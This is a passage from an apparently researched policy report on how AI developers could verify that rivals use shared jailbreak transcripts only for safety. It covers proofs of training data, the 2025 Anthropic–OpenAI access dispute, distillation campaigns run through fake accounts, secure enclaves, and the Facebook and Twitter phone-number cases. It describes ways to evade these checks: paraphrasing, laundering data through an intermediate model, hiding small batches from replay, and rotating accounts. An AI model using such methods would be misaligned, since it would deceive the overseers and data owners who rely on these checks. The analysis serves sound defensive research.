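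Whether a string was in a prompt or an answer may also indicate the kind of training. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to predict the response and not the prompt, a convention Liang and colleagues describe. A company that teaches its model to refuse an attack replaces the original answer with a refusal. Strings in the sender's prompts may then leave little trace, and strings in the original answers leave none. If a string from an answer turns up, the recipient probably trained a model to reproduce the answers, as in distillation. That would be an odd way to teach refusal, but the recipient might have been building a tool that imitates jailbroken models to test its defences. The string would therefore be enough to justify asking for records but not to establish misuse.

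These tests also miss uses that involve no training, such as choosing between versions of a model or reading the transcripts for ideas.

### Training records and data lineage

A data-lineage log is the most useful record for an auditor inside the company. It records where each file came from, what people or programs made from it, and which runs used it. Meta traces personal data through its internal systems this way. For shared jailbreaks, a complete log would connect the original 1,000 transcripts to the 50,000 synthetic ones and then to every model trained on either, a connection that no test of the finished model can establish.

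However, a company writes its own logs and can leave things out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using cryptography to tie the log to the training run. Before training, the developer commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, the programs that processed them, and the rules for which data is eligible. The developer then proves that every batch came from the committed data and that each update followed the agreed procedure.

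Of these methods, an eligibility rule comes closest to checking purpose. It could allow files from other Forum members only in runs that train a filter, and the proof would fail if such a file entered any other run. But the manifest's description of the sources is still only a claim. If an engineer labels a rival's transcripts "internal testing", the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the run used a file with that label.

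### Proof of training data

A developer could also let an outsider check a whole training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described a training transcript, a full account of the run that the developer must commit to before knowing which parts the verifier will check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this idea into a protocol they call proof of training data.

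1. The developer computes a hash of every training example. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character of the example changes. The developer combines the hashes, together with a random number, into one seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example would change the order of everything.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
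4. It gives the verifier the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order. Using about 1% of the examples, it then checks whether each checkpoint shows the temporary drop in loss that models have on data they have just trained on.
6. The verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, re-runs suspicious stretches and some others, and compares the results with the saved weights.

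The checks in step 5 use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. Re-running stretches of training takes more computing, in proportion to how much the verifier repeats, and requires hardware that can reproduce the developer's training. The verifier also sees the developer's data, weights and code. A rival could hardly play this role, but an independent auditor might, perhaps on a secure computer that both sides trust.

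Choi and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to test several ways a developer could misreport its training. A developer might join the start of an honest run to the end of a secret one, but the weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth the jump also fails, because the invented checkpoints lack the temporary drop in loss on recent training data. If the developer leaves out data that it claims to have used, the drop is missing for that part of the batch.

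Adding undeclared data is harder to catch, since the verifier can't test a model on examples it doesn't know about. Re-running a stretch of training exposes the addition only if the verifier picks the right stretch. The researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would go undetected. They also list unsolved attacks that make tiny changes to the weights or misreport settings such as the learning rate. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training.

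A shared safety file is this kind of modest addition. In the GPT-2 run, the model processed about 490 million tokens between checkpoints. A thousand transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would total 2 million tokens, or 0.4% of that amount. The smallest addition in the experiment was 5%.

### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records each training step as it happens. For every update, it stores hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after, in a chain that the developer can't alter later without breaking it. It also immediately replays a random 1% of the steps. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

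The record can show that a particular text was not in the data as well as that it was. A sender could therefore ask whether any of its 1,000 transcripts entered a run, and get an answer without seeing the rest of the recipient's data. A hidden batch that the recipient never declared would come to light only if the system happened to replay that step. With *k* hidden steps, the chance of replaying at least one is

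1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 95% for 300 steps. But if each step handles 500 examples, the whole file fits into two, and the chance falls to 2%. For small files the auditor would have to insist on replaying every step of fine-tuning. That would roughly double the computing cost of that stage, which is usually far smaller than that of the main training.

The practical version also relies on disguised software running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the software's behaviour, but a well-funded company with a strong motive might try.

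The hashes identify only exact text, so a paraphrase passes this check, as it does the tests from outside. A recipient could also train one model on the transcripts, have it write ordinary coding examples, and train its product on those. The record of the product's training would be accurate and contain nothing from the sender. To catch this, an auditor would need the training records of every model that wrote training data for the product, which in a large company could mean dozens of runs.

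### Proofs that keep the run secret

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle spare developers from showing anyone their data and weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can certify a model's answers, every step of a training run, or a single property of the training. Only those that certify every step tie the model to particular data. Liang and colleagues' protocol avoids that computation by proving the finished model's loss instead, so it can support a membership test but does not prove what the training data was.

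Proving every training step is still very slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that VeriLoRA, the first system to prove steps of LoRA fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 100-step fine-tuning run would take about seven hours, which a company might accept. Proving initial training at a frontier company would take far longer, because it involves millions of steps on much larger models.

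Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a faster design. During training, the developer would publish hashes of its calculations, and devices controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between computers. The auditor would then pick some steps, and the developer would prove only those. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, both of which are common at the frontier.

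In June 2026 the same researchers wrote that no technical means existed to check a developer's claims about a training run, and that regulators rely on what developers report. That suggests no frontier developer had used a proof of training data that an outsider could check. Liu and Sharma published their system three months later and presented it as ready for academic and openly released models. A sender that wants evidence from a frontier company today would have to negotiate something simpler, such as letting an independent auditor read the company's logs and re-run its shorter fine-tuning stages.

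## OpenAI's access to Claude: letting a rival test without handing over data

A sender can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the material on its own computers, letting the recipient use it there, and withdrawing access if it suspects misuse. AI developers already sell access to their models this way. A customer's software sends prompts through an application programming interface (API) and gets answers back, while the model stays on the developer's servers. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic used this control to cut off a competitor, OpenAI, from its model Claude.

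Anthropic was protecting a commercial product rather than safety data such as jailbreaks, but it faced the same problem as anyone who shares such data. A rival that said it was testing for safety might also have been improving its own models.

### The dispute over GPT-5

Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its programming tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was "industry standard". According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI also denied using the API to work on its own code.

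WIRED first reported the dispute. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

The companies may have been describing different activities. If an engineer had Claude Code fix a bug in GPT-5's training software, that would count as helping to build a competing product under almost any reading of the terms. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers is harder to classify. Anthropic's public complaint was about Claude Code, while OpenAI defended its evaluations, and their statements don't show what OpenAI's staff had done.

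Anthropic said it would continue to allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The permission overlapped with the disputed conduct, which OpenAI described as benchmarking. Anthropic could have made compliance easier to check by giving OpenAI a separate evaluation account with a registered list of tests, a cap on requests and no access to Claude Code.

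Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act. Two months earlier, it had cut most of the access to Claude held by Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited a shortage of computing power and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". If a supplier can withdraw access to stop misuse, it can also do so to block a competitor's honest safety tests.

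### One test, two uses

Suppose OpenAI sends 500 prompts about self-harm to Claude and to a draft of GPT-5. Claude gives dangerous advice in 5 cases and the draft in 25, so the safety team knows the draft needs work. The draft also refuses 60 harmless questions that Claude answers well. Fixing those refusals would help people who need support, but it would also make ChatGPT more pleasant to use and easier to sell. If OpenAI kept Claude's 500 answers, it could also train on them.

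Anthropic's logs would look the same in all three cases. They would record the account, the prompts and Claude's answers, but not which team read the scores or whether anyone saved the answers for training.

The logs are more useful for finding programming work. A customer who uses Claude Code sends it parts of a real program, which look quite different from 500 questions about self-harm. Coding benchmarks fall between the two because their tasks also involve repairing real programs.

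### The supplier's powers

Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service* requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use Claude. Anthropic may suspend access if it "reasonably believes" that a customer is breaking the rules on use, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Suspension is much quicker than a lawsuit because Anthropic doesn't have to prove a breach first.

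Suing for damages would achieve little against a large competitor. The terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that paid $1 million in fees and gained $50 million from the misuse would owe at most $1 million. Anthropic could still ask a court to stop the misuse.

Suspension also doesn't remove answers the customer has already saved. Under the terms, customers own Claude's answers only if they comply, so a customer in breach might lose that right. Anthropic would still have to find the copies, and would again depend on the customer's records to do so.

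OpenAI also had reason to worry about the arrangement, because a company that tests Claude through the API sends its test prompts to Anthropic's servers. The current terms forbid Anthropic to train on those prompts and require it to treat them as confidential, which in effect places a purpose restriction on Anthropic too. The customer has no logs that would show whether Anthropic complies.

### The safety tests of summer 2025

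In the same summer, the two companies tested each other's models by agreement. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public. OpenAI used Claude through the public API, so it didn't need a copy of the model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

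OpenAI and Anthropic published their results on 27 August, less than four weeks after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping instructions secret but generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of questions in hallucination tests (which check whether a model states false information as fact), making them more cautious but less useful. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved most robustly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for drug-making instructions.

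Publishing the results reduced the competitive risk, because other developers could read them too. But a tester also sees answers that it doesn't publish. OpenAI's report includes several examples of Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which a company could use for distillation if it collected enough of it.

The tests also had some influence on research that makes models more capable. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings reinforced its own evidence that reasoning models are useful "both in overall capabilities and in alignment and safety", and that it continued to prioritize research on them. OpenAI had found similar results internally, so Anthropic's tests probably changed little.

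### Copying Claude through fake accounts

OpenAI was a known customer, so Anthropic knew whose access to cut off, but the companies behind the largest distillation campaigns hid their identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, which the company had found by September. The table gives the exchange counts that Anthropic published for individual companies.

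| Company | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
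| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic based these attributions on its own logs. It has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports stricter export controls on China. In some of the February cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms and corroborated the attributions.

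A single account in such a campaign can look ordinary. According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If the work had been spread evenly, each account would have sent about 26 requests a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

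Anthropic looks for connections between accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations targeting the same narrow skill from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

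These methods work because the campaigns were large. A company with permission to run safety tests could collect a useful training set without producing an unusual pattern. If it ran the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified three times, it would have 1,500 trajectories from Claude, close to the number that improved Qwen's coding in the SecureVibe experiment. The gain would probably be small for a rival whose model was already as strong as Claude, but the supplier would see only a normal benchmark run in its logs.

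### Blocking accounts and limiting answers

A supplier can ban the accounts it finds, but their operators can often replace them. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some dealers recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person.

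Dealers also save customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models. SenseTime didn't need a Claude account to get them, so Anthropic had no account to suspend. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

A supplier can also limit what its model's answers contain. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The summaries make copying less effective but also give an honest safety tester less to examine.

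Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. If that reduction applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges would still get through. That is far more than the fine-tuning experiments needed, although copying a wide range of skills would take more data than those experiments did.

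The defences also cost revenue and can block legitimate requests. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its system for blocking extraction attempts below 0.1%. At 0.1%, ten million legitimate requests would still produce 10,000 mistaken blocks. OpenAI says it bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

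### Sharing methods of detection

One company's defences can push distillers towards another company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable because its safeguards were too strong. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Developers therefore all benefit from sharing what they learn.

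Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, offers other companies lessons from its defences. Developers also warn each other about other kinds of misuse. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

Purpose restrictions suit network addresses and payment patterns fairly well, as they do other indicators of compromise. Sharing the prompts that distillers use is riskier for the sender. Anthropic watched one developer try more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then use the successful ones in a larger campaign. A list of those techniques would help a competitor protect its own model, but the competitor could also use it to extract Claude's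 reasoning.

Anthropic could keep the list and run the techniques against the competitor's model, reporting only how many worked. An API would keep the model secret from Anthropic, but the competitor would still see every prompt on its own servers.

### Secure enclaves and controlled environments

Data owners who want stronger protection can keep their data in a controlled environment, where researchers log in remotely, analyse the data, and take away only results that a reviewer has approved. Health services use such environments for patient data. If a Forum member kept its 1,000 jailbreaks in one, rivals could study them without downloading the file, although a researcher could still remember an attack.

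A secure enclave removes the need to let anyone see the data. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. The sender puts in the jailbreaks, the recipient puts in its model, and only a program that both have approved can use them.

Before sending anything, both companies need to confirm that the machine is running that program. They do this through remote attestation.

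1. The companies agree on a program that runs the jailbreaks against the model, grades the answers and releases one total score. Both read the code and calculate its hash.
2. A cloud provider starts the program inside an enclave. The hardware calculates its own hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside. Each company sends it a fresh random number. The chip then signs a statement that contains the hash, the public key and the random numbers, using a secret key that belongs to that chip.
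4. Each company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against its own. Its random number shows that the statement is new and not a copy of an earlier one.
5. The sender encrypts the jailbreaks with the public key, and the recipient does the same with its model. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

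A large model also needs graphics processors, which have to support encrypted memory and pass a similar check.

Attestation establishes which program is running, but the companies still have to check that the program does what they want. A line of code that saved failed answers "for debugging" could leak the jailbreaks, and the program's hash would still match. The recipient might also submit a safer model than the one it sells. To discourage this, the program could publish a hash of the model's weights, which an auditor could later compare with the commercial version. Both companies must also trust the chip's manufacturer and hope the hardware has no serious flaws, since researchers have extracted secrets from several earlier types of enclave.

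### Pilots with AI evaluators

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data without seeing it, has tried this approach with AI evaluators. Its paper *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot on cloud computers with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The partners ran the pilot because nobody had yet shown that such methods were practical for AI evaluations.

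OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a step towards commercial use. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer doesn't see the test and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

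These projects suit a sender that wants to test a rival's model without giving away its test set, but they are less helpful to a recipient that wants to use the data to make its own model safer.

### What an enclave cannot support

The recipient learns very little from a single score about how to repair its model. If 300 of the 1,000 jailbreaks succeed, the recipient knows it has a problem but can't see what the successful attacks have in common. The sender could release a few examples. The experiments on refusals suggest that this might be enough for common attacks, but it probably wouldn't be enough for unusual ones.

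The score can also be wrong. When OpenAI tested Claude, an automatic grader made enough mistakes in one jailbreak scenario to matter, and Claude performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for them. If an enclave released only the total, nobody could read the answers to find such errors. An independent reviewer could check some of the answers inside the enclave, but then one more person would see the data.

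An enclave also cannot stop a product team from using the scores to choose which version of a model to sell, although the sender could limit the number of tests and record each one.

Fine-tuning the recipient's secret model is the hardest case. In principle, the recipient could send its model into an enclave, where an approved program would train it on the jailbreaks, and then get the new weights back. The enclave could prove that the program trained the model only to refuse the attacks. But it couldn't control what the recipient did with the weights afterward, and the recipient would keep any gain in general capabilities.

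The sender couldn't check the weights for such gains by reading them. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes. A thousand transcripts of 2,000 tokens come to about 8 megabytes of text, so the weights have room for about 8,000 copies of the whole file. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, so a sender can safely release it but can't treat new weights the same way.

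If the trained model stayed in the enclave, the sender could keep some control, but the recipient would have to run its commercial product there and let somebody approve its training program, which may be as secret as the model. Few developers would accept these conditions to get a thousand jailbreaks.

Training a separate filter inside the enclave is more realistic. The recipient would take out only the filter, which returns the probability that a request is an attack. The filter might memorise parts of some jailbreaks, but it would give the recipient little help with coding or mathematics.

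## Facebook and Twitter: security phone numbers used for advertising

Facebook and Twitter both asked users for phone numbers to keep their accounts secure, then let advertisers use those numbers to find the same users. People who give a website their number have no record of what the company does with it, whereas Anthropic had logs of what OpenAI's staff asked Claude. A developer that sends jailbreaks to a rival is in a similar position to the Facebook and Twitter users, and fears that the rival will accept the data for security and then make money from it.

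The best-known of these security features is two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, often a code texted to the user's phone. Advertisers value the same phone number because it identifies one person. A shop can upload its customers' numbers, and the platform will show the shop's ads to accounts with matching numbers. The platform can find more matches if it holds more numbers.

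The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceiving consumers, investigated both companies. The Department of Justice sued Facebook in 2019 and Twitter in 2022 on the FTC's behalf. Both companies settled, so the government never had to prove its allegations at trial. Facebook neither admitted nor denied them.

### What Facebook told its users

Facebook introduced two-factor authentication in May 2011, and for seven years users had to supply a phone number to turn it on. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), a sign-up screen used in the mobile app from November 2015 to March 2018 asked for the number "for us to text you security codes". Users could open a page about why Facebook wanted the number, which mentioned account security, connecting with friends and getting back into a locked account,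 but neither the page nor the screen mentioned advertising.

Between April and November 2018, Facebook used vaguer wording on its desktop website, where it said a phone number would help users reset a password, "find friends, and more". Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, examined a similar screen and found that the words "and more" linked to Facebook's data policy. (PII is personally identifying information, such as a phone number.) The policy said that Facebook used the information it had about people to choose advertisements for them. A very careful user could have followed the link and worked out that this might include the security number.

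Facebook did not promise on its screens to use the numbers only for security. The government argued that it was still deceptive to name a security purpose and leave out the advertising, because people would have wanted to know about the advertising before deciding whether to give their number. After May 2018, they could have used an authentication app instead of giving their number. The complaint documents three years of these screens but doesn't estimate how many people gave a number because of them.

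### Testing Facebook from outside

Venkatadri and colleagues at Northeastern and Princeton showed in early 2018 that advertisers could use the security phone numbers. The researchers had access only to the page where advertisers upload lists of phone numbers or email addresses, not to Facebook's internal systems. Facebook didn't tell advertisers which users matched a list, but it estimated how many of the matched users were active each day.

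The obvious test is to upload a list with and without a particular number and see whether the estimate rises. Facebook had blurred its estimates, which made this harder. By uploading many lists, the researchers worked out how the blurring worked:

1. Facebook rounded the true count to a multiple of two.
2. It added or subtracted a random amount, drawn evenly from a range of 20 consecutive values.
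3. It rounded the result to a multiple of ten.

Uploading the same list again produced the same random amount, so repetition didn't help. But adding a fake phone number, one too long to be real, produced a new random amount without changing the true count. The researchers made 50 lists of one fake number each and combined every pair with the list they were testing, which gave 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 estimates of the same count.

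They then looked for a list on which one more active user would raise the count to the next multiple of two. An increase of two should move 2/20, or 10%, of the 1,225 estimates (about 123) out of the lowest value. The researchers counted a drop of more than 90 as a match, because chance had never produced a change of more than 60 in their trials. When they tested the method on five of their own phone numbers and email addresses and on a set of fake ones, it classified all of them correctly.

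The researchers bought new SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a Facebook user. They set the relevant privacy settings on one of their own accounts to the strictest level, added a number for two-factor authentication, and checked daily whether it had begun to match. They tested other sources in the same way. When a number or address began to match, they bought ads targeted at it and checked whether the ads appeared on the account.

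| How Facebook got the number or address | When advertisers could use it | Test advertisement arrived |
|---|---|---|
| User's profile | Within 6 days | No |
| Messenger app | After 9 days | No |
| Alerts about unfamiliar logins | After 17 days | Yes |
| Two-factor authentication | After 22 days | Yes |
| A friend's uploaded contact list | Within 36 days | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Not within a month | Not tried |
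| An advertiser's own list | Not within a month | Not tried |

The fresh number served the same purpose as the planted strings described earlier. Nobody else had given it to Facebook, so a match had to come from the copy the researchers supplied. It also gave clearer evidence than a string in a training set would, because an advertising system has to match a number exactly, while a language model may retain only a faint trace of one sentence.

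The missing advertisements in the first two rows show why a sender shouldn't count on seeing signs of misuse. Facebook had made those numbers available to advertisers, but it auctions advertising space, and another bidder may have won. Even for the numbers that worked, fewer than half of the test advertisements arrived, although the researchers bid four times the default price.

The researchers tested a handful of phone numbers on their own accounts, which was enough to show that the practice existed but not how many people it affected. Their method could detect only this type of matching, not other uses of the numbers in advertising. It also relied on Facebook's estimates for uploaded lists, which Facebook later removed after the same researchers reported that the estimates could leak facts about users. The change protected users' privacy but also took away the tool that had exposed the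 misuse. The researchers thought they could adapt their method to another statistic.

The journalist Kashmir Hill brought the study to a wide audience in September 2018, and *Facebook Is Using Your Two-Factor Authentication Phone Number to Target Advertising* (Schneier, 2018) quoted her report at length. Facebook defended the practice, saying that it used the information people provide to offer them something better (The Jakarta Post, 2018). The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the findings contradicted earlier statements by Facebook's representatives. Facebook kept using the desktop sign-up screen for almost two more months.

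### Twitter's own disclosure

Twitter reported its own misuse on 8 October 2019, when it announced that phone numbers and email addresses given for security "may have inadvertently been used for advertising purposes", as quoted in DW's *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads* (2019). It already had good reason to check, because a study by Venkatadri and colleagues had named its matching service as one that might have the same problem, and the government had charged Facebook over the practice less than three months earlier.

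The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) describes three kinds of request through which Twitter collected the data. About 2 million users gave a phone number for two-factor authentication. Another 37 million gave a number or email address to recover a lost account. About 104 million gave a number or email address after Twitter detected suspicious activity and asked them to prove who they were. Twitter would not restore full access to many of these users' accounts until they provided the information.

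The requests began in May 2013. From January 2014, advertisers could match their own lists, or lists bought from data brokers, against users' email addresses. From September 2014, they could also match them against users' phone numbers. The misuse continued until at least September 2019.

A large company could do this by accident. One team builds the login feature and saves the number in the user's account record. Another team builds the advertising service, finds a field called "phone number" and uses it, and nothing in the record shows why the user supplied the number. Similarly, an engineer could use shared jailbreaks in the wrong training run after finding them in a folder with no note of the restriction.

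The government didn't have to prove that Twitter had acted deliberately. It alleged that Twitter "knew or should have known" that it was violating a 2011 FTC order, which prohibited it from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. Twitter's disclosure therefore didn't spare it a penalty. The disclosure did inform users, but only after years in which they couldn't object.

One of the charges against Twitter rested on Privacy Shield, a set of rules for companies that moved personal data from Europe to the United States. The rules included a purpose limitation much like the GDPR's, and Twitter had certified every year since November 2016 that it followed them. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could punish a company for deceiving the public if it claimed to follow the rules and broke them. An AI developer that publicly promised to use shared safety data only for safety might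 face a similar charge, although the government would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

### The penalties

Facebook paid $5 billion and Twitter $150 million. Facebook's payment is a poor guide to the penalty for misusing security phone numbers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019), the FTC based its calculation on about 900 million views of Facebook pages with allegedly deceptive statements about privacy. It treated each view as a violation of an order Facebook accepted in 2012, and the settlement came to $5.56 per view. The government brought the phone number charge separately, under the general ban on deception rather than as a violation of the order.

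Twitter's penalty is more informative because the alleged violations of its earlier order did concern the security data. It was a little over $1 for each person affected, and equal to about 18 days of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue of $2.99 billion. Nobody has published how much of that revenue came from matching security numbers, so we can't tell whether Twitter lost more than it had gained.

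Both settlements also restricted what the companies could do with data they already had. The FTC said Twitter may not profit from the data it collected deceptively, and The Record reported that Twitter agreed to tell users what it had done. Facebook's new order bans it from using phone numbers for advertising if it has identified them "through its source tagging system" as supplied for security before the order took effect. The ban doesn't cover a number if Facebook's records didn't show where it came from. Facebook may also use a number that it obtained separately, for instance from the user's profile. Numbers that users supply later fall under a broader rule against misrepresenting how Facebook uses personal information.

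An AI developer that promised not to train on "any transcript that our records identify as shared" would be making the same kind of promise. It would protect the sender's transcripts only if the developer had labelled them as shared.

### The privacy assessments

Facebook had an outside assessor for most of the years it was collecting these numbers. The 2012 order settled charges that Facebook had misled users about who could see their data. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were adequate, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

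The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how much these assessments could miss. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained profile data that an app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users, to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its privacy controls were effective. The scandal broke a year later. The FTC eventually ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms built from it.

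In that case Facebook was the sender. It gave outside app developers access to users' data under policies that limited its use, such as a ban on passing it to advertising networks or data brokers. Developers agreed by ticking a box, and Facebook generally didn't vet them first, relying instead on punishing violations it learned about. According to the US Department of Justice, Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding how severely and quickly to act. After the scandal, Facebook investigated where the data had gone, but couldn't trace most of it or establish how developers had used it.

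Facebook never told its assessor that a developer's commercial value affected enforcement, and this did not appear in any of the assessments. Critics argued that the assessments relied too heavily on what Facebook's managers said. If managers say the company enforces its policies, an assessor can confirm that a policy and an enforcement team exist and still miss how the team treats valuable partners. An assessor could have found the pattern by taking a random sample of violations and comparing each punishment with the developer's revenue.

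PricewaterhouseCoopers' defenders can reply that the FTC asked it to judge the privacy programme as a whole, not to search for every violation. "Reasonable assurance" is an ordinary auditing standard that falls short of a guarantee, and an assessor cannot easily discover a practice that the client conceals. The reports were also useful later, when the government accused Facebook of failing to run a reasonable privacy programme. It quoted Facebook's claim in the reports that it had controls to deal with the risks from outside developers.

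A more sceptical assessor could still have missed the misuse of phone numbers. The 2012 order required Facebook to guard against "unauthorized" collection, use and disclosure, and Facebook had authorised the advertising. The assessor could have confirmed that the numbers were safe from hackers and app developers but never asked whether the advertising team should have them. To find the problem, somebody had to compare the sign-up screens with the data that the advertising system used. An auditor checking on shared jailbreaks would likewise have to start from the agreement with the sender, because the recipient's internal policies may allow more than the agreement does.

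The 2019 settlement changed the rules for assessors. Facebook still chooses the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice, and the company can't dismiss the assessor without a vote of independent directors. No finding may rest mainly on management's assertions. The assessor must list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each conclusion and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, and the assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC as confidential or as trade secrets.

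The new rules needed court approval, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia gave in April 2020 in *U.S. v. Facebook, Inc* (2020). In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18, and the company challenged the FTC's power to impose them. The 2019 settlement provides for 20 years of assessments, so they are due to continue until 2040.

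### Tracing data inside Facebook

An honest company can also fail to keep a purpose restriction because it doesn't know where its data goes. In 2022 Motherboard published an internal Facebook document from 2021 in which engineers warned that they lacked enough control over the company's systems to promise regulators "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They added that regulators expected this kind of promise, which increased the risk that Facebook would make false statements by mistake.

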